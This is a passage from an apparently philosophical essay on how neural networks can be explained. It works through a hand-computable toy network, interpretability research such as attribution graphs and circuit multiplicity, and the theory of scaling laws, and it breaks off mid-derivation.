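Hodgkin and Huxley couldn't see how sodium got through the membrane, so they fitted part of their model to measurements. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can calculate everything that happens inside it. Here is a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units, $h$ and $g$, which come between the inputs and the output:

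$$
h = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - 0.5x_2), \qquad g = \max(0,\; -x_1 + x_2), \qquad \text{output} = 3h - g
$$

A positive output means "yes" and a negative one means "no". If the inputs are 1 and 2, then $h = \max(0, 2 - 1) = 1$ and $g = \max(0, -1 + 2) = 1$. The output is 3 − 1 = 2, so the answer is "yes".

This calculation has the form of a DN explanation, with the inputs as the particular conditions and the formulas in the place of laws. To trace causes instead, we can set one hidden unit to 0, leave the other alone, and see what happens to the answer:

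| Change | $h$ | $g$ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Set $h$ to 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Set $g$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes |

Removing $h$ turns the "yes" into a "no", so the answer depended on $h$. Removing $g$ only makes the output larger. The original deduction uses both units and doesn't show this difference, but we can calculate the effect of each removal from the same formulas. So in a network this small, the two kinds of explanation use the same facts. In a large one, nobody can see from the formulas which units matter, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

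### Can a list of weights explain an output?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that every output of a neural network has a DN explanation, however large the network is. They reason that adding detail to an explanation doesn't stop it from being one. Suppose a steel ball bearing rolls across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it. We could add the friction, the distance and the detailed laws of magnetism to the explanation. It would be harder to follow, but it would still be a deduction from laws.

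Erasmus and colleagues' main example is a network that sorts mammograms (breast X-rays) by tissue density, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in a clinic it agreed with experts on 90% of images across four categories. The network has 18 layers and about 11 million weights. To explain why it put an image in a particular category, Erasmus and colleagues would list the image's pixel values, all the weights and connections, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category. The network's output follows from these, just as "yes" follows in the small network.

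They accept that nobody could take in such a list. But they think explaining something is different from understanding it, and that people who call networks unexplainable really mean that they can't understand the explanations. In their view, interpreting a network means turning one explanation of it into another that people understand better.

Páez objects that a list of weights isn't a law. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded any statement that only sums up a finite number of particular facts. "The weight from the first input to $h$ is 2" is a particular fact about one network, and a list of 11 million such facts is still not a law.

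He is right that the weights belong among the conditions. But the deduction also uses general statements about how each unit turns its inputs into an output. The formula for $h$ covers infinitely many pairs of inputs, including pairs nobody will ever try. We can use it with the other formulas to work out what would have happened with different inputs. For example, inputs of 1 and 3 would have given $h = 0.5$, $g = 2$ and an output of −0.5, which means "no". The formulas describe one network, much as "this spring stretches 2 centimetres per newton" describes one spring. Hempel might not have called either a law, but on Woodward's account both can explain.

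It is an empirical fact that a particular computer carries out the arithmetic in the formulas, since a faulty chip might not. This fact can give the explanation the empirical content that Hempel and Oppenheim asked for, even though the formulas look like pure arithmetic.

Páez's second objection is that nobody can check the weights, so nobody can know that the premises are true. He says that we have no direct access to the hidden layers, and that many settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well. The second point is correct. In the small network, we could double both weights leading into $h$ and halve the weight leading out of it, from 3 to 1.5. For inputs of 1 and 2, $h$ would be 2 and the output would still be 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2. All other outputs would also stay the same, so nobody could distinguish the two versions by their inputs and outputs alone.

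But someone who has the file can check which version it is. The objection therefore fails for networks with published weights, and for the developers of unpublished networks. It holds for a customer who can only send questions to a company's model, because that customer has to trust the company's description of it.

Páez also thinks that talk of causes in a network is only an analogy, because a network is a mathematical object and no physical quantity passes from one unit to the next. This counts against Erasmus and colleagues' use of Salmon's theory. But when researchers set $h$ to 0, they change a number stored in a computer, and the computer then displays "no" instead of "yes". Páez notes that different runs may use different physical parts of the computer, but that doesn't seem to matter, since Putnam's square peg fails to fit the round hole whether it is wood or steel. Páez himself says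 that a theory like Woodward's would have suited networks better.

### Does the list unify anything?

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, agrees that a DN explanation can be complex, but argues that complexity is a problem on Kitcher's theory. Kitcher wanted explanations to derive many different conclusions from few patterns of argument. Explaining the mammogram network's outputs takes a huge number of premises, one for each weight, and the conclusions are all about breast tissue. Prasetya concludes that the outputs have no explanation on Kitcher's theory unless someone can derive the weights from a smaller set of principles.

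Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation that unifies less is a worse explanation but still an explanation. This doesn't work as a reading of Kitcher, who counts a derivation as an explanation only if it belongs to the set that unifies best. Without that restriction, the length of a flagpole's shadow would explain the flagpole's height.

Their better reply is that we should judge theories by how much they unify, not by single derivations, and that the same network design can also sort photographs into 1,000 categories. We can then treat the weights as values that fill the blanks in a pattern, as the masses and positions of planets do in Newton's theory. One short pattern (multiply, add, replace negative sums with zero, repeat) gives the outputs of a great many networks.

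But this pattern would be the same for a network that sorts photographs of dogs, so a doctor can't learn from it what in the image mattered. We would also still have to accept 11 million weights as separate facts, and many of them probably made no difference to the output for this image. Most of the work of explaining an output is in simplifying such explanations, and Erasmus and Brunet point out that researchers have methods for doing this.

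### What mechanistic interpretability requires

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on its explanations:

- They are about the network itself, not about a larger system that uses it, such as a chatbot that can also search the web.
- They refer to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails this condition.
- They trace how each step leads to the next, without gaps.
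- Evidence could show them to be false.

The third condition excludes explanations that only cite a law, such as saying that a heated metal rod got longer because all metals expand when heated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are defining what belongs to a field and don't deny that other explanations are useful.

The small network shows why they draw the line there. When both hidden units are above zero, its output is

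$$
3(2x_1 - 0.5x_2) - (x_2 - x_1) = 7x_1 - 2.5x_2,
$$

which is positive when $x_2$ is less than 2.8 times $x_1$. The cases where one of the units is zero fit the same rule, so for positive inputs the network answers "yes" exactly when $x_2 < 2.8x_1$. The rule always gives the right answer, but it doesn't mention $h$ or $g$. It would be equally true of a network with no hidden units that simply calculated $7x_1 - 2.5x_2$. Someone who knew only the rule couldn't predict what happens when we set $h$ to 0.

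Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be "explanatorily faithful", meaning that each stage of the explanation matches what the network computes at that stage. The rule isn't faithful in this sense, but the step-by-step deduction from the formulas is, and it is also a DN explanation. So the definition allows explanations by laws but excludes those that stop at a regularity. Even those can answer some questions. If we ask why the network answers "yes" to 1 and 2 but "no" to 1 and 3, a good answer is that the boundary lies at 2.8.

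The definition leaves open how much detail to give. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this depends on what the explanation is for, since someone who must guarantee that a model is safe needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer it. They also admit that mechanistic interpretability relies on an unproved conjecture that people can understand whatever is important in a network's computations. If a network used concepts that no person could grasp, mechanistic interpretability would have little to offer, even though the network's outputs would still have causes and Erasmus and colleagues would still say that they had explanations.

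### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such a chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done something similar, or it might have learned from its training text to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

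The model's hidden units, or neurons, are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the neurons' activity with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any time. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, one group of features responds to Texas.

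They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that also takes images, gives the formula:

$$
A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}
$$

The contribution of a source to a target is the source's activity times the weight of the connection between them. In the small network, $h$ contributes 1 × 3 = 3 to the output and $g$ contributes 1 × (−1) = −1, which add up to 2. In a large model, the contributions form a big diagram called an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues dropped the minor contributions and grouped related features by hand.

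In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to make the model output "Austin". A direct path also connects "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named a different state capital. When they suppressed the features that make the model name a capital, it continued with something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the text to find the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the Dallas text, the model output "Sacramento".

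The last result is the most convincing, because damaging a model can easily make it give a wrong answer but is unlikely to make it give the capital of exactly the state that the researchers put in. The result also meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for saying that activity in a network represents something. The activity has to carry information about the thing, the network has to use that information, and putting the activity where it doesn't belong has to cause a predictable error.

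This explanation includes a general pattern, since the second step works for California as well as for Texas. By Woodward's criterion, this generality is one reason why it explains the output. We would have learned much less about how the model reached "Austin" from a chain that worked only for Texas.

But the chain has gaps. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, and nobody can interpret the remaining differences. Attention layers move information from one word to another, but the method treats attention as fixed, so the graph doesn't show why information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence. Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is also built into the method, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

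"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even the Dallas case is incomplete if an explanation must be a causal chain without gaps. Lewis would have said it gives a useful part of the output's causal history.

### Filling the gaps

Researchers had filled some of these gaps by 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the same task in a model's own neurons, without training a replacement model. They found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the output by altering those neurons. This answers the worry that the steps exist only in the replacement model. The interpretability website Neuronpedia offers Dallas–Austin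 graphs that include attention, made by applying a method from the group OpenMOSS to Qwen3-1.7B, a model with about 1.7 billion weights.

The labels were another weak point, since researchers had chosen them by looking through examples. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this step. Its program groups features by what activates them and what they affect. A language model then writes a description of each group, and the program scores how well the description predicts the group's behaviour. ADAG recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had already analysed, and found a group of features responsible for a trick that gets a model to give harmful advice. A score makes it easier to reject a wrong label, although a description can predict when features are active and still be wrong about what they do.

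Interventions can mislead too. The interpretability company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from a larger Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined what such a result shows. In one experiment, a small model chose between two capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had for other countries changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so they probably carried no information about the country.

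The small network can behave in a similar way. Setting $h$ to 0 changes the answer for inputs of 1 and 2. But if we replace $h$ with 0.5, its value for inputs of 1 and 3, the output is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the answer is still "yes". Copying only $g$ from those inputs gives 3 − 2 = 1, which is also "yes". The answer becomes "no" only if we copy both. So to explain why the network answers "yes" for 1 and 2 but "no" for 1 and 3, we have to mention both units, although setting them to 0 suggested that only $h$ mattered.

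Yavuz then gave two-step questions to three models with one to two billion weights. In each case he copied in the activity of 12 selected neurons from a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. In 26 of 32 cases the model began its answer with the intermediate step, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar". Copying the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

This is weaker evidence than the switch from Austin to Sacramento. The models often stop at the intermediate step by mistake anyway, so merely disturbing them could have produced some of these answers. Yavuz found signs of this when activity from unrelated questions also made the models much less likely to prefer the right answer.

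### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Researchers call the parts and connections responsible for a behaviour a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that there are other ways to describe a mechanism. In the 1990s, for example, researchers described some networks as simple machines that move between a few states. But in most work on mechanisms in language models, researchers now look for circuits. This raises the question of whether a behaviour has only one circuit.

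Different networks can do the same thing in different ways, like the two multiplying machines that Cummins described, so we can't infer a network's circuit from its behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 networks that had learned to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All of them were always right. In each network, the researchers looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, meaning that copying those units' activity from another sequence nearly always made the network give that sequence's answer. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

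A single network can also seem to have many circuits, which is more troubling. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every part of it. They found 85 circuits that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 descriptions that fitted each circuit.

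They also started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms, and by the usual standard of intervention, the network carried out both, in a total of 159 different ways.

A single unit can fit several descriptions. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each either 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any value above 0 as "on", the unit computes OR. If we count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. Both descriptions are correct, but each leaves out part of what the unit computes, which is the sum.

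The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the typical number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks but are also much larger, so it is hard to say which effect matters more for them.

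Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is to accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network, even if others do so equally well. The other is to demand more of an explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help much, since it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation for having one more unit than another. A stricter demand is that an explanation account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. That would exclude both OR and AND as full descriptions of the unit that adds.

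The stricter demand seems right if we want to know why a network gave a certain output. Méloux and colleagues test a circuit by removing everything else and checking whether the circuit still works. But the network had all its parts when it produced the output, and it carried out one calculation. In the small network, $h$ alone would have given 3 and therefore "yes", but $g$ was there too and lowered the output to 2. Something that would have been enough to produce an effect need not be what produced it. For example, the cat would have spilled the ink if your knee hadn't frightened it away.

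So Ayonrinde and Jaburi may be right that each network has a single ideal explanation, while Méloux and colleagues are right that the usual tests don't distinguish it from other explanations.

Language models also have more than one circuit for a task, at least by the usual tests. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model is given a sequence like A B C D, then later A B C, and has to continue with D. They ran a program that finds circuits by deleting connections that seem to make no difference. The program found different circuits for common words than for rare ones, but this is weak evidence of two mechanisms, because the circuits for each kind of word also worked on the other. In all but the smallest of five models, the connections that most of the circuits shared gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

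The program may be choosing between redundant connections. If either of two connections is enough, the program can delete one as long as it keeps the other, and small differences in the input can decide which one it keeps. On this view, the 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found are mostly different samples of the same mechanism. They also trained small models that used separate parts for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. That makes the negative result more credible, though they didn't look for differences inside the components that their circuits connect.

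It may not hold for other tasks or methods. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make when looking for circuits, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

Yavuz's results suggest that the model's confidence also matters. In 28 cases, copying all 12 neurons reversed the model's preference between the two answers. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. He chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test. Still, we would expect it, because a small change almost anywhere can reverse a weak preference.

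Choosing the size of a circuit's parts is also difficult. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components stay much the same across examples of a task, but also look much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but they also change from one example to the next. A neuron circuit that explains one answer well may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will produce the next one.

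## Scaling laws as explanations of network performance

A language model's average error over many examples is far more regular than the circuits behind its individual answers. Researchers measure this error as a loss per token, where a token is a word or word fragment. If the model gave a probability of $p$ to the token that came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 1/7 gives about 1.95.

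A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the network's size, its training data or the computation spent on it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. When the models had plenty of text, so that only their size held them back, the losses followed the formula

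$$
L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076},
$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, leaving out those that store the vocabulary. Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. To halve the loss, one would need about 9,000 times as many weights. Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050.

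They knew that these trends had to flatten out eventually. The formula lets the loss fall towards zero, but nobody can always predict the next word. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with a floor:

$$
L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}
$$

Here $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and looked for the five constants that brought the formula closest to the measured losses, using a method that gives outliers little influence. They got $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion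 tokens of training text, this gives

$$
L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.
$$

They built this model, called Chinchilla, to test their advice on how to use a fixed amount of computation. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so the same amount of computation can train a bigger network or process more text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the network bigger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same computation with a quarter of the weights and did better on a large range of tasks.

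According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the earlier advice was wrong partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues had trained their models. Developers gradually shrink the steps that gradient descent takes during training. Kaplan and colleagues shrank them on the same schedule regardless of how much text they meant to use, which made short training runs look less effective than they could have been.

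In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula, getting $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had added to the error. The new constants raise Chinchilla's calculated loss only slightly, from 1.94 to about 1.97, but they reduce the part due to limited text from 0.16 to under 0.08. So two versions of the formula can give nearly the same loss for a model while their estimates of how much one cause contributed to it differ by a factor of two.

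Developers now use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train and on how much text, and to judge whether a new design is an improvement. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, the ratio used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that one ratio can serve for every budget when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule minimizes only the training loss for a given training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it will be cheaper to run.

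### What a model's size explains

Explaining a model's low loss by its large size and the law that loss falls with size has the form of a DN explanation, but it leaves out the amount of training text. Gopher is four times as large as Chinchilla, but Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives it the higher loss because it was trained on less text. In that formula, 1.69 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 comes from the unpredictability of text and has nothing to do with the network. So size explains differences in loss between models better than it explains why Chinchilla's loss is 1.94.

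With those corrections, the explanation does well on the first of the three tests for a regularity, whether it holds under interventions. Kleiber's law is hard to test this way, but researchers can train a network with 16 times the weights on the same text. Adding weights makes the network wider or deeper, and the choice might matter. Kaplan and colleagues checked by varying the shape while keeping the number of weights about the same. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

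Researchers also have to retune the training for each network size. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, define the loss in a scaling law as the lowest loss that any such tuning achieves. The law therefore describes well-trained networks, so a badly trained large network is not a counterexample.

How far the laws hold is less clear. Kaplan and colleagues' trend for size covered six orders of magnitude, but Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend, so forecasts based on small models differ from those based on larger ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a scaling law is a local empirical model and not a universal theorem. In most of the comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), an alternative formula predicted losses outside the fitted range more accurately than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula did.

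The constants also depend on the text. The estimates of $E$ in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) include 1.37 for one collection of text and 2.40 for another. This is expected, since some text is easier to predict, but anyone who changes the text has to fit the formula again. The advice about budgets seems to carry over better. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web pages and on computer code, the best split between size and text hardly changed.

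A scaling law can explain a model's loss much as the gas law explains why Anna's balloon popped. We can use it to work out what would have happened otherwise. With half as much text, for example, Chinchilla's loss would have been about 1.97 by the original constants. But the law can't explain why loss falls with size, or why it falls at this rate. To explain that, researchers have to derive the law from something else.

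### Deriving the exponent

Anyone who wants to derive the exponents first has to know what they are, and the estimates differ widely:

| Fit | Exponent for size | Exponent for text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Much of the gap probably comes from the floor. Suppose that eight times as much text halves the part of the loss above a floor of 1.7, from 0.4 to 0.2, which gives an exponent of 1/3. The whole loss falls only from 2.1 to 1.9, so fitting a power law with no floor would give an exponent of about 0.05. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) suggests that this is why Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095 was so low. Theorists have sometimes tried to explain a number that later work revised, as happened with Kleiber's law.

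One proposal, from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan and in related work by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, is that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. Suppose the inputs vary in only $d$ independent ways, and a network with $N$ weights can divide them into about $N$ regions and fit each one with a flat patch. With $d = 2$, a hundred regions make a 10 by 10 grid, so each is a tenth as wide as the whole. In general the width shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$. The error of a flat patch grows with the square of its width, and the loss with the square of the error, so

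$$
L - E \propto N^{-4/d}.
$$

An exponent of 0.34 would then require about 12 dimensions, and Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 about 53. The derivation explains why more weights help and why they help less and less. It's hard to test on language, though, because nobody knows how to count the dimensions of text without further assumptions.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network learns separate skills, the most useful first. Suppose a network needs the $k$th most useful skill with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. A network with room for $n$ skills lacks the rest, whose frequencies add up to an amount proportional to $n^{-a}$. If the number of skills it can learn is proportional to its number of weights, the exponent for size is $a$.

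The same assumptions determine the exponent for text. If a network needs the same number of examples to learn each skill, then $D$ tokens are enough for about $D^{1/(1+a)}$ skills, and the exponent is $a/(1+a)$. With $a = 0.34$, the exponent is 0.25, which is fairly close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28 but well below Besiroglu and colleagues' 0.37, which has a standard error of only 0.02. So the simplest version of the theory looks wrong if the refit is right. The theory might still hold if the number of skills a network can learn isn't proportional to its number of weights.

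*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the fact that language models represent more features than they have dimensions. A three-dimensional space has only three mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents six features, some must overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. This overlap is called superposition. When many directions are spread out as evenly as possible in $m$ dimensions, the square of the overlap between two of them is typically about $1/m$. If these overlaps cause most of the error, the part of the loss that depends on the network's width $m$ should fall as $1/m$.

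Liu and colleagues tested this in a small model by using weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, to change how much the features shared directions. With little sharing, the network represented only the most common features, and the loss followed a power law only if the features' frequencies did, much as in Michaud and colleagues' theory. With a lot of sharing, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequencies. In four families of real language models, they estimated an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width, slightly below 1.

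The weight decay experiment seems to me better evidence than the match with real models. Several quite different assumptions lead to a power law, just as Miller's monkey and real writers both produce Zipf's law, so predicting about the right exponent does little to show which theory is correct. Researchers learn more by changing the supposed cause and finding that the exponent changes as predicted. But Liu and colleagues could run this test only in a small model with no layers for processing text.

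### The text or the network

If the exponent comes from the text, we should be able to predict it by measuring the text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They assume that more training text helps mainly by letting a model use words further back.

Their derivation uses two measurements. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to Hoffmann and colleagues'). In a sample of $D$ tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about $D^{-1/2}$, so a model can detect real ones only up to a distance of about $D^{1/(2\beta)}$. The second is how much easier the next token becomes to predict when one knows the previous $n$ tokens. The remaining uncertainty above its floor falls roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$.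 Putting the two together gives

$$
L - E \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.
$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values were $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. When models were then trained from scratch on different amounts of each text, their losses fell at about the predicted rates.

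This is impressive because Cagnetta and colleagues didn't adjust anything to fit those losses. They did need trained models to estimate $\gamma$, since no text is long enough to count every possible sequence of words, but different kinds of model gave similar values. The main limitation is scale. Their models could use only the last few tens of tokens, and they don't know whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

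Other researchers trace the exponent to the network and how it learns. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers to predict random walks on a graph of about 8,000 points joined by random links. Neither the links nor the walks followed a power law, but the models' losses did. So a power law in the data isn't necessary for a scaling law, although it could still be the reason language models follow one.

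Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents for today's language models are fixed, and that changing the text changes only the constants in front. For training time, and so for the amount of text, they expect 1/3. The reason lies in the last step of a language model, which turns its raw outputs into probabilities. A network can become more certain by making those outputs larger. If their scale is $s$, the network stays unsure only about inputs close to the boundary between two answers, and the loss from these is proportional to $1/s$. The slope of that loss is proportional to $1/s^2$, so gradient descent slows down as the network improves:

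$$
\frac{ds}{dt} \propto \frac{1}{s^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \propto t^{1/3} \quad \text{and} \quad L - E \propto t^{-1/3}.
$$

For size, they combine the $1/m$ rule from superposition with a similar rule for depth. If a network's width and depth grow in proportion, its number of weights grows as the cube of the width, which again gives an exponent of 1/3. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are both close to this.

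That calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers mostly train language models with variants of it, such as Adam. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, compared seven methods in a single-layer model. Under Adam, the loss during a run didn't follow any single power law. But when they picked the best settings for each amount of data, the lowest loss fell with an exponent of about 1/3 for every method. If large models behave the same way, a better training method lowers the loss without changing how fast it falls as the data grow.

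Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 are well below 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right, but about different stages of training. On this account, a model's predictions are vague early in training, and the statistics of the text matter most. Later, the predictions become sharp and the exponent becomes 1/3. This is plausible, since Cagnetta and colleagues worked with fairly small amounts of text. One could test it directly by altering the correlations in a large body of text and training models on it until their predictions are sharp. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula implies that the exponent would change, whereas Liu and Gore expect it to stay the same.

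In a similar small-scale experiment, Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer models on text from progressively simpler language models, the last of which generated each word based only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. Neither theory predicts this pattern, though such simple text may be too unpredictable for Liu and Gore's argument to apply.

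In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers still don't know why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. They compare scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which scientists also found before they could derive them.

### From loss to task scores

Most people care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

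Some jumps in performance may come from how researchers score a task. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all of them are right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves about 11% of the problems, and at 95% it solves about 60%. A moderate improvement at each step thus produces a large rise in the score. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain why some scores fall as models get better at predicting text.

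The trends also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared how well models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did when they measured it on computer code. So the explanation "it scores well because its loss is low" is incomplete unless it specifies which text was used to measure the loss.

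Two studies can disagree even when they use the same task and measure loss on the same text. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used different models and a different question format. A few of the failures may be easier to fix. One reading test showed no trend in one of the studies because the models' losses were too similar, and a trend appeared across a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might make scores more predictable. For now, explaining a high score by a model's size requires evidence that scores on that task, tested in that way, rise with size.

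## Explaining trained networks by symmetry, stability and selection

Two networks can have exactly the same loss and quite different weights, like the two equivalent versions of the small network with hidden units $h$ and $g$. So a formula for the loss can't explain why training ends with one version rather than the other. In principle, we could explain it by following gradient descent step by step from the starting weights, but researchers have also found explanations that skip most of the steps.

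### A quantity that training leaves unchanged

Consider a network that multiplies its input $x$ by one weight and then by another, so that it computes $a \cdot b \cdot x$. The trainer wants the output to be twice the input, which requires $ab = 2$. Many pairs of weights would do, such as 2 and 1, or 4 and 1/2. Suppose training starts at $a = \sqrt{3}$ and $b = 0$, with the loss $L = \tfrac12(ab-2)^2$. If the steps of gradient descent are so small that the weights move continuously, then

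$$
\frac{da}{dt} = -(ab-2)\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -(ab-2)\,a.
$$

The rate at which $a^2$ changes is $2a$ times the first expression, and the rate for $b^2$ is $2b$ times the second. Both rates equal $-2(ab-2)ab$. So $a^2$ and $b^2$ always change at the same rate, and $a^2 - b^2$ stays at its starting value of 3.

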